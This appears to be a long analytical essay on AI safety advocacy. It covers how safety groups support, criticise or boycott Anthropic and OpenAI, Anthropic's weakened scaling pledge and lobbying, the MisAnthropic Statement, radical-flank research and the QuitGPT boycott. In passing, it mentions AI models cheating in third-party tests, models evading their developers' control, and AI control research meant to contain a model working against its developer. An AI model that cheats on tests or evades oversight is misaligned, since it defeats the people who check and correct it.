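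In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share prospectus that its seven founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave. The trust would then take over, but he regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Anyone who backs Anthropic for its caution is therefore relying mostly on the founders.

### OpenAI as a precedent

Safety advocates have trusted a developer before. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and employed many of the researchers who worried most about advanced AI, including Anthropic's future founders. It later set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI smarter than people.

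Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by 2021 because they disagreed with its direction. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned amid disputes over how much to prioritize safety (Fortune, 2026). By June the company had disbanded its Superalignment team. Futurism's *OpenAI Insiders Say They're Being Silenced About Danger* reports that OpenAI had also threatened to take back departing employees' shares unless they signed strict secrecy agreements. Chief executive Sam Altman said he had not known about this, but the news site Vox then found that he and other executives had signed documents implying that they knew.

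Neither careful employees nor the board kept OpenAI careful. The board removed Altman in November 2023 but soon had to take him back. Formal control of a company may not help much in a dispute with a popular chief executive. Tallarita has a similar worry about Anthropic.

Anthropic now has the same reasons to change as OpenAI had, including investors, rivals and a very expensive product. Its supporters can reply that its founders foresaw OpenAI's change and left to build something better, which is a fair point about their motives but doesn't remove those reasons. One precedent cannot show that Anthropic will change too, but it does show that a company's good reputation among safety advocates can be out of date within a few years.

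### Whether support increases its influence

Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that Anthropic recruits and keeps the best researchers partly because it supports regulation and invites scrutiny, while a political committee funded by an OpenAI founder puts off OpenAI's staff. Researchers who choose an employer for its safety record probably do strengthen that employer, because skilled researchers are scarce.

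Governments have been harder to influence. The Pentagon signed deals with Anthropic competitors that accepted fewer restrictions, and The Next Web concluded that being the safety-conscious company had made Anthropic a target. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to immediately restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, though the Commerce Department later lifted the order.

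Anthropic also needs most kinds of support less than it used to. It raised $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion in a private share sale, so an extra customer or a favorable essay matters very little to it. Safety groups can still offer credibility with lawmakers, which Anthropic cannot easily buy.

The greater difficulty is that the company controls its influence and may use it for things its supporters dislike. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour data centres, which some of the coalition's newest allies are fighting.

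### Whether rivals copy it

There are some signs of a race to the top. OpenAI did not join Anthropic in publicly backing SB 53, but in 2026 both endorsed SB 315, an Illinois law that imposes similar duties and also requires outside audits. OpenAI also overtook Anthropic on risk assessment in the July ratings. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) attributes this to a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing.

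It is hard to tell whether OpenAI was copying Anthropic or responding to the same pressures. SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, so opposing it would have achieved little. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, takes both companies' endorsements of the bill as a sign that the leading developers do not expect the law to be burdensome.

Rivals have been much less willing to copy practices that cost them money. According to Amodei, they use Anthropic's strict biological filtering against it in sales pitches, and they took Pentagon contracts on terms that Anthropic had refused. This fits evolutionary models of AI races, in which players imitate whatever earns more. A practice spreads when it costs companies little or when customers and lawmakers reward it.

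Companies can also follow one another in weakening their safety commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives developers a reason to loosen them further. Anthropic may speed up the race simply by building very good models, because its rivals have to keep up.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it is not enough for an AI company to race more safely than its competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. On this view, a company that improved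 its own safety practices but did little to end the race would fail at the more important task.

### Whether supporters can still criticise it

Anthropic's draft federal bill is the best test so far. Mowshowitz, who often praises the company, called the bill unacceptable as soon as it leaked. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, promising to revise the language on preemption and make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought the reply missed the main problem, that Anthropic had circulated such a bill at all. The criticism had some effect, although people who had never supported Anthropic also objected.

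On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

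Supporters can be free to criticise a company without having leverage over it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people made important decisions because of Anthropic's safety promises, which the company then broke. An engineer who joined because of a pledge to pause can complain when the company drops the pledge, but the company keeps the years of work. Supporters would have more leverage if they said in advance what would make them leave, and then left if it happened.

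### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They write in the preamble that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing to build superintelligence, but that they singled out Anthropic because only it presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

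The statement's signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI, which could concentrate power and escape human control, yet is racing to build it first. They accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

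According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the Center for AI Safety organised it. The contact addresses on the website belong to the Center. The Center's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes it only as joining a coalition of signatories. The text has no named author.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* lists more than 90 signatories. Soares, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the leaders of both PauseAI organisations want to slow or stop AI development, while Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, and the entrepreneur George Hotz want to speed it up. Another signatory, Thomas Wolf, co-founded Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models openly. The list also includes the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields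 Medal in mathematics, the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury and the head of the Authors Guild.

Some of the signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and the Authors Guild is in disputes over the use of books to train models. But these interests explain only some of the signatures, since most signatories are academics or campaigners.

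Tegmark and two other leaders of the Future of Life Institute signed, although their institute had rated Anthropic the safest of nine developers four months earlier. The two positions are consistent, because a company can be the safest of nine and still be "not a safe AI company" by an absolute standard.

#### Self-improving AI

The Center for AI Safety made three charges when it announced the statement. One is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

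Anthropic's filings support this. Its prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, and Claude reportedly made more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Mowshowitz reads the business plan as having self-improvement at its core, and reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

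The facts are largely undisputed. Whether they amount to hypocrisy depends on whether a careful company does more good by developing advanced AI first than by refusing to race, the same question that divides the coalition.

#### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The Center also accuses Anthropic of weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original 2023 version, the company promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of risk without the required protections. The promise might have required it to pause while its competitors continued.

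Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version, in February 2026. It now says it will consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Purnell reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, that Anthropic will not delay if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. In return, the company promised public risk reports every three to six months, outside review of them in some circumstances, and safety efforts that at least match its competitors'.

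If three developers with similar models all adopted this rule, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to consider a delay, however dangerous the models became. The rule could slow down only a company that was well ahead, and that company would decide for itself whether it was ahead and whether the risk was high enough.

Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped development, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that the change was not a U-turn. Anthropic's argument has some force, because a single company that pauses for long may lose its influence and reduce the danger very little. But the old pledge gave outsiders a fixed limit to monitor, and they could point to a clear breach if the company broke it. Mowshowitz describes the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any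 time.

The new policy also describes what Anthropic thinks every developer should have to do, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to doing it. If Anthropic fails to meet those standards, at least while it is ahead of other developers, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford would treat that as a sign that its voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

Without the pledge, nobody outside Anthropic could count on the company to slow down, though it did delay some training in November.

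#### Lobbying

The Center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety laws. It says the company resisted California's SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act, and privately argued for federal rules to override state ones. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that the record is more complicated. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally supported it. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The following year, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

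The Center answers that Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its plans. SB 53 fits this pattern because Anthropic was already publishing much of what the law requires. The draft federal bill also fits, because it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Mother Jones adds that only risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control would count.

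Distrust of the president could also explain the high threshold. Charlie Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic had received a sudden order in June. In a letter to California's governor on October 15, it said officials should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. It opposed mandatory "kill switches" for entire models and preferred narrower steps such as disabling one AI agent, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. A company might prefer a judge to an official because it wanted to escape regulation or because it feared political abuse, so the draft alone does not show Anthropic's motive.

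#### Anthropic's answer and the people who did not sign

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). At the listing the next day, Amodei said "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, which does not answer any of the charges. Anthropic's representatives had already defended the policy change and the draft bill, and Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin in October addresses many of the same issues. In September, when reporters asked what the company stood to gain from its warnings, a spokesperson said in Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

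The signatories did not ask investors or Anthropic for anything specific. This made the statement easier to sign, but it also means that Anthropic cannot satisfy them without giving up the race. The statement may work well as a warning to the public, but it fails as conditional treatment because it sets no condition.

Some critics of Anthropic did not sign the text. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert told the news site Gizmodo that he found it too strong. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, told Gizmodo that some organisations agreed in private but preferred not to sign because they feared damage to relationships or funding. His claim is plausible, but he named none of these organisations, so outsiders cannot check it, and an organiser has an interest in counting silent groups as supporters.

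### Friends, enemies and companies

Two safety groups that work together may find it awkward when one supports Anthropic and the other calls it reckless. The psychologist Fritz Heider studied this kind of tension in the 1940s, and Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary expressed his idea mathematically in *Structural Balance* (1956). They gave each friendly relationship a plus sign and each hostile one a minus sign. A triangle of relationships is balanced, and should be stable, when the product of its three signs is positive.

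| Groups A and B | A and the company | B and the company | Product | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | Stable |
| + | − | − | + | Stable |
| − | + | − | + | Stable |
| + | + | − | − | Unstable |
| − | − | − | − | Unstable |
| − | + | + | − | Unstable |

If groups A and B are friends, but A supports the company and B opposes it, the product of the three signs is negative. Changing any one sign would make it positive. A could turn against the company, B could start supporting it, or A and B could fall out.

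For larger networks, the theory makes a stronger prediction. If everyone has a view of everyone else and every triangle is balanced, the network must be either one friendly camp or two camps hostile to each other. This is because any two friends of a given group must be friends with each other, as must any two of its enemies, and all its friends must be hostile to all its enemies. The AI safety coalition should therefore eventually split into supporters and opponents of Anthropic. Dossier, a site hostile to both, claims the coalition has already split into "Anthropic loyalists" and a "shutdown faction".

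Plus and minus signs are too simple to represent some people's views of a company, which is a serious limitation when the subject is graded treatment. Hubinger works for Anthropic and publicly agreed with a man who had just resigned from it in protest. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

Agreement about other companies can also hold two groups together. Groups A and B might agree about four developers and disagree only about Anthropic. While they are friends, four of the five triangles they form with the developers are balanced. If they fell out, only the triangle with Anthropic would be balanced. Cartwright and Harary measured partial balance in much this way, by the share of closed loops whose signs have a positive product. By that measure, A and B should tolerate their disagreement. A coalition that discusses only Anthropic loses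 the stabilizing effect of agreement about other companies.

The statement is a harder test of the theory because people who oppose each other signed it together. In 2024, after Anthropic had given the amended SB 1047 half-hearted support, an opponent of the bill listed both Anthropic and Hendrycks as good targets for boycotts or ostracism in From the New World's *E/acc Cancel Culture?*. If Anthropic and Hendrycks counted as allies on that bill, the triangle was balanced. By November 2026 Hendrycks had turned against Anthropic, which made all three relationships hostile. The theory predicts that two of the three should then become friends, and two prominent accelerationists did sign the statement, which Hendrycks's organisation had arranged.

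There are reasons to doubt this apparent success for the theory. The Center now counts Anthropic's lukewarm position on SB 1047 as resistance, so the two may never have been allies on that bill. Hendrycks also says that the members of his coalition "disagree on almost everything", which suggests that the relationships among them are still mostly hostile. And Dossier attacked Anthropic and the signatories in the same article, even though this made a triangle in which all three parties were hostile to one another. A later, weaker version of the theory allows such triangles and fits this case better.

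The signatories could unite around their dislike of Anthropic, though their reasons differ. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reported in July that startup founders resent the company for releasing products that compete with those of its own partners, and that advocates of open models distrust its warnings about such models. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in the article that public fear of AI gives the company "leverage to get regulations done in their favor". Amodei replied to critics of his position on open models that Anthropic had never advocated banning such models.

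Safety campaigners object that Anthropic's preferred rules are too weak, while accelerationists object that they would burden smaller competitors. Both groups can sign a complaint about "self-serving regulation", so the wording allowed a wide alliance. That alliance would probably break up as soon as anyone proposed a replacement for Anthropic's bill. A joint campaign by Hendrycks and Verdon on another issue would be much better evidence that opponents had become allies.

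### Co-optation

Hendrycks's claim about funding raises the possibility of co-optation, in which jobs, money, access or a share in decisions soften a critic. The ties between safety groups and Anthropic are often public, but whether they have softened anyone usually has to be inferred.

Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety work, also led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy associated with him, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a hostile commentary, notes that people from both groups were among the first to spread Coxon's resignation message, within 15 minutes. It argues that these groups are less independent than they appear, but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone.

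The grants are real, but Encode's behaviour does not fit the claim that they protect Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, who works at Encode, wrote one of the most detailed attacks on Anthropic in 2026. A grant could still make a group slightly slower to criticise or lead it to choose softer words, and outsiders could not see this.

Jobs are another documented tie. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he speaks only for himself and discloses that he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. People who think well of Anthropic are more likely to take a job there, so friendly views among its employees do not show that the job changed their minds. Showing that would require comparing what the same people said before and after they joined.

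Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, says he stays because he hopes his work will make extinction less likely. He writes that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones, and that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe their rivals are less responsible. Hubinger says Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

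The idea that the company co-opts people by buying their silence does not fit those who say such things under their own names, but a subtler form of co-optation is harder to rule out. Marks and Hubinger mostly blame the race, while Coxon blames the companies for running it. Yet even Coxon answered "No, not yet" when WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, according to Amuse on X. Those who left and those who stayed seem to agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether staying helps. Gizmodo reported that Mrinank Sharma, another safety researcher who resigned, said he wanted work that let him act in line with his principles.

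Outside evaluators face a similar problem because they need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, still questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, though it agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was low. Evaluators would be even freer to disagree if companies could not turn them away, which is one reason to want the law to guarantee access.

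The largest financial ties between safety groups and AI developers may still be to come. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, according to NPR. If they gave 1% of that to safety groups, the gifts would total $2.3 billion, more than four times what Coefficient Giving has directed to work on AI risk since 2016. Many donors would presumably be sincere, and some might welcome criticism of their employer. But the value of their gifts would depend on Anthropic's share price, and so would the budgets of groups that came to rely on them. A group that wants to be free to oppose the company should start looking for other donors before that money arrives.

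## Cooperation and pressure by different groups

A group that works closely with a company, or relies on gifts from its employees, may find it hard to attack the company in public, but another group can do so instead. One group might help OpenAI design a safety test while another pickets its offices. This division of labour works only if the hostile groups do not ruin the friendly groups' chances of working with the company. A single group can also treat companies differently, for example by boycotting OpenAI while leaving Google alone, but such a campaign has to do more than send customers to a rival.

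### The radical flank effect

In 1984 the sociologist Herbert Haines, who studied the American civil rights movement, introduced the term "radical flank effect" for the good or bad effect that a movement's radicals have on its moderates. Most white Americans at first found Martin Luther King too radical, but he looked moderate once Malcolm X entered the debate, according to The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben’s radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*.

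King benefited because people compared him with someone more extreme. Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, thanked God for the combative environmentalist David Brower, who made it "so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable".

Radicals can also strengthen the moderates' bargaining position, as Vox (2017) notes, since a company may settle with one group to avoid something worse from another. Suppose a moderate group asks a developer for outside audits that would cost it $10 million, while a radical group wants a training ban that would cost it $1 billion and has a 5% chance of getting one. If agreeing to the audits cuts that chance to 2%, the developer's expected loss from a ban falls by $30 million, which is more than the audits cost, so it should agree. If agreeing wouldn't change the radicals' chances, their campaign gives the developer no reason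 to agree. The threat therefore helps moderates only when conceding to them would satisfy some of the lawmakers or voters the radicals need.

Radicals harm moderates through guilt by association. Some people judge every environmental group by the few activists who drive metal spikes into trees to stop loggers, and opponents of a movement have good reason to encourage this.

### Experiments on radical tactics

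Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether contrast or guilt by association has more effect. They also separated radical tactics from radical demands, which earlier research had not tried.

The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, concerned animal rights. Everyone read about two groups. Depending on the version they read, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food, and it either marched peacefully or used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and pouring blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks. The second group was moderate, and its description was the same for everyone. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, used the same design for the climate movement. In that experiment, the radical group damaged fossil-fuel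 companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

One group's radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the climate experiment. Both effects are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radical group lost much more support than the moderate group gained. In the animal rights experiment, it lost 0.95 points, about four times the moderate group's gain.

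Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than carefully worded aims.

PauseAI's demand for a pause is far-reaching, but the group does not allow illegal protest. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer, some activists who wanted to break the law founded a separate group, Stop AI. If the experiments are a good guide, PauseAI's demand does little to make moderate safety groups more popular, and Stop AI's tactics may do slightly more.

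This conclusion is uncertain for two reasons. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues say probably encouraged them to contrast the groups. Political opponents also often claim that moderates and radicals are really one organisation, but nobody in the experiments tried to persuade participants of this.

Later results are mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented newspaper articles to 485 people in an experiment about a British university's catering and to 455 people in one about fracking in the United States. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it lowered support for the radicals instead.

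Radical tactics may also harm the cause as a whole. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff in which extreme protests made people identify less with movements such as animal rights. However, Simpson and colleagues, two of whom also worked on those experiments, found no drop in support for the wider cause.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on how radical AI protest groups affect moderate ones. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, the British research organisation Social Change Lab wrote that there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. It planned to test messages about harms such as job losses and extinction on about 1,600 people, but not the effect of radical groups on moderate ones.

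AI safety groups have already faced guilt by association. On April 10, 2026, someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary weapon, and police arrested a suspect. Some online commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and disclosed that the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that both groups said he had never been a member. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy) reported that mainstream safety groups also quickly distanced themselves.

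This was an alleged crime by one man, so it is weak evidence of the effect of organised protest. But people blamed a group that forbids violence because of just a few messages on a public server.

### The divestment campaign

The best evidence that radical demands can help comes from the US climate debate. In 2012 the activist Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org began a campaign to make universities sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. Five years later, few institutions had sold, and the campaign had had little effect on the major companies' share prices.

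Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, then at the University of Michigan, used software to analyse 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. They wrote in The Conversation that divestment spread rapidly as a topic and that previously marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax, gained ground in the debate. McKibben's moral attack on the industry also turned into a discussion of "stranded assets", fuel reserves that companies may never be able to sell. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England then took up the subject. Naomi Klein's more extreme call to "shred capitalism" had far less effect.

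In the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, Hoffman concluded that radicals can "shift the entire ecology of a debate". That is plausible, but the study was not an experiment. Governments were negotiating the Paris climate agreement in the same years, which would have brought carbon limits into the news anyway. More coverage of a carbon tax also doesn't mean that one is close to passing.

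McKibben made a radical demand but used mostly lawful tactics, so the experiments suggest he would have helped moderates little. However, the experiments measured support for a moderate group, while Schifeling and Hoffman measured which ideas the press discussed. Campaigners for an AI pause could similarly get journalists to discuss milder limits on training without increasing support for the groups that propose them.

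### What moderate work does to a person's judgement

Groups that specialise in cooperation or pressure may also come to see companies differently. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) argues that moderate work is good for one's judgement. He works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on fairly cheap precautions that AI companies could adopt. He uses "radicals" to mean people who campaign for costly restrictions, such as those in PauseAI.

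Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff, who know the subject well and notice when he bluffs. He makes specific requests, so he can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less about AI, and they have to think about what will get those audiences' attention. He believes this makes many radicals careless in their reasoning. He accepts that moderates can become too friendly to companies, and doesn't claim that better judgement about details makes the moderates' strategy right.

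A PauseAI volunteer who had worked in machine learning replied that this did not match their experience. One recent campaign accused Google DeepMind of breaking specific testing commitments, and the campaigners considered how its staff would feel. But the volunteer admitted having trouble getting real conversations with people at frontier developers, and those conversations are the advantage Shlegeris values most.

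Other commenters doubted that company staff are such good critics. Moderates who test every argument on these staff may gradually accept their assumptions about what is possible. Friendship also makes it harder to believe that someone's work is harmful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that moderates at Open Philanthropy had preferred conclusions that sounded reasonable. His example was a 2020 forecast whose median date for human-level AI was about 2050. Defenders of the forecast pointed out that it also gave roughly a 25% chance by 2040. Another commenter replied that people can hold extreme beliefs and still choose moderate strategies. This seems right, since Shlegeris himself describes AI companies as "lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

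When someone asked what his approach had achieved, Shlegeris said companies were researching AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that works against its developer, and to some extent planned to adopt it. A sceptic thought they would probably have done so anyway. Nobody has measured whether moderates or radicals judge companies better, so the dispute rests on personal experience. But each side has information the other lacks. Moderates can tell campaigners which promises a company is quietly dropping, and campaigners are better placed to notice when a company has been misleading the moderates.

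### Whether to build a mass movement

Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that safety groups should create a popular movement. He argues that useful AI policy changes with the technology, while a movement needs a fixed demand. If a movement had been founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, its demand would have become unworkable within a few years.

Leicht also expects other causes to take over such a movement, because job losses and anger at technology companies attract more people than arguments about loss of control. Organised campaigning could also discredit support that already exists. He thinks the 99 senators who voted in 2025 to strike down a proposed freeze on state AI laws were responding to what looked like genuine public opposition. If safety funders had built that opposition, supporters of the freeze could have dismissed it.

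His remaining objection is about radical flanks. He accepts that they can help moderates when the public sees the two groups as clearly distinct, but thinks this is very unlikely in AI safety, where the same funders may pay for both the protests and the policy work.

da Rui and Fournes make the opposite case for PauseAI. They argue that a movement must exist before a sudden political opportunity arrives, because nobody can build one in time afterwards. PauseAI had recently run its first campaign across 12 national groups, though its money was due to run out in October 2026.

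A London protest in early 2026 partly supports both sides. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* found that the people its reporter asked had not followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although it dominated the headlines that week. The organisers had clearly reached people outside AI policy. Those people would be hard to rally over the wording of a bill, which is roughly Leicht's worry.

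The anger over data centres is another partial test. Safety groups did not have to create it, and many of the people involved care more about electricity bills than about superintelligence. Leicht was right that other concerns would attract more people, but that is less of a problem if safety groups ally with those people without trying to lead them.

In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht proposes a much more varied set of organisations, some openly Republican and others working with unions. Researchers and neutral experts would leave campaigning to separate groups, which could then take more risks. He points to California's bill SB 1047, which some groups fought hard for. Most safety organisations suffered when the governor vetoed it. He argues that the damage would have been limited to the groups that took the risk if the organisations had openly disagreed with one another beforehand.

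In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab also recommends having a variety of groups. She thinks the climate movement benefited from having some groups that changed how the public thinks and others that pressed for specific changes. Leicht wants moderates to keep further from protest than Rogers does.

### Choosing one company as a target

Campaigners also have to decide which companies to press. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models a campaign as a demand, a reward if the company meets it and a threat of harm if the company refuses. In the model, campaigners choose their target, and companies can change their behaviour beforehand to make themselves less likely targets.

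Campaigners often boycott only one company because dividing a boycott among several can make it too weak to change any of them. Suppose a boycott can persuade 300,000 customers to leave, and a company will change a policy only if it loses at least 200,000. The boycott succeeds against one company, but if it is spread evenly over three, each loses 100,000 customers and none changes its policy. Customers also find it easier to leave one company when its rivals offer much the same product.

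Research on environmental ratings suggests the opposite, since firms cut their emissions further when more of their peers were also rated. But a rater can add another company fairly easily, whereas people who boycott every chatbot have to give up something they use daily.

Companies that escape a boycott will improve only if they believe their conduct affects whether they are targeted next. If campaigners choose the company with the weakest finances, its rivals learn to protect their finances. The organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT that began in early 2026, cited both OpenAI's conduct and its vulnerability. They wanted to punish the company's political ties, but they also wrote that ChatGPT's lead was fragile and that its users were mostly young and progressive.

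*Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a similar appeal by the historian Rutger Bregman. He said that people could switch from ChatGPT in ten seconds at essentially no cost, that its market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year, and that OpenAI was on course to lose $14 billion in 2026.

### The QuitGPT boycott

QuitGPT started after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Ethical Consumer's *ChatGPT* also lists Brockman's funding of Leading the Future, the network that opposes state AI laws, as a grievance. The boycott surged at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks after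 Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms.

The organisers first claimed about 17,000 pledges. *Cancel ChatGPT* (Farrant, 2026) reported that by March 2 they claimed 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean cancelling a subscription, sharing a message or signing up on the website. According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, they later claimed four million, a figure that combined signatures, social media shares and data on app use. The same person could easily be counted several times.

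In an interview for *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers put the number of participants at 4.5 million and estimated that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations. Even by their own estimate, fewer than one participant in 20 cancelled a paid subscription because of the campaign. At $20 a month, 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year, about 0.3% of the $14 billion loss that Bregman expected.

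There seems to be no independent count of cancelled subscriptions. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated how many people deleted the ChatGPT app, but deleting it doesn't cancel a subscription, and many users never paid for one. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US deletions on Saturday, February 28, were up 295% from the day before. The organisers claimed an increase of almost 600%.

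ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% that Saturday, but after the weekend they were only 2% below the previous week. Much of the drop was probably the usual Saturday lull.

Claude's popularity grew a lot, but from a low starting point. It rose from 124th in Apple's US App Store on January 28 to first a month later, and on March 2 its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's US downloads had already jumped 37% the day before OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, so publicity about Anthropic's refusal explains some of the growth.

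The organisers also say that Altman admitted to staff that he had handled the deal badly. That is some sign of pressure, but it is a much smaller concession than giving up the contract.

### Whether changing chatbots reduces risk

A customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude moves revenue from one frontier developer to another. Anthropic scored only slightly higher than OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's July ratings, and an OpenAI model cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Anyone who switches for safety is therefore supporting a company that is probably a little more careful. People who think nobody should build frontier systems would see little benefit unless customers stopped paying any of the developers.

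The money is also too small to affect the race directly. If all 200,000 customers had moved to Claude, their $48 million a year would have been less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its public offering.

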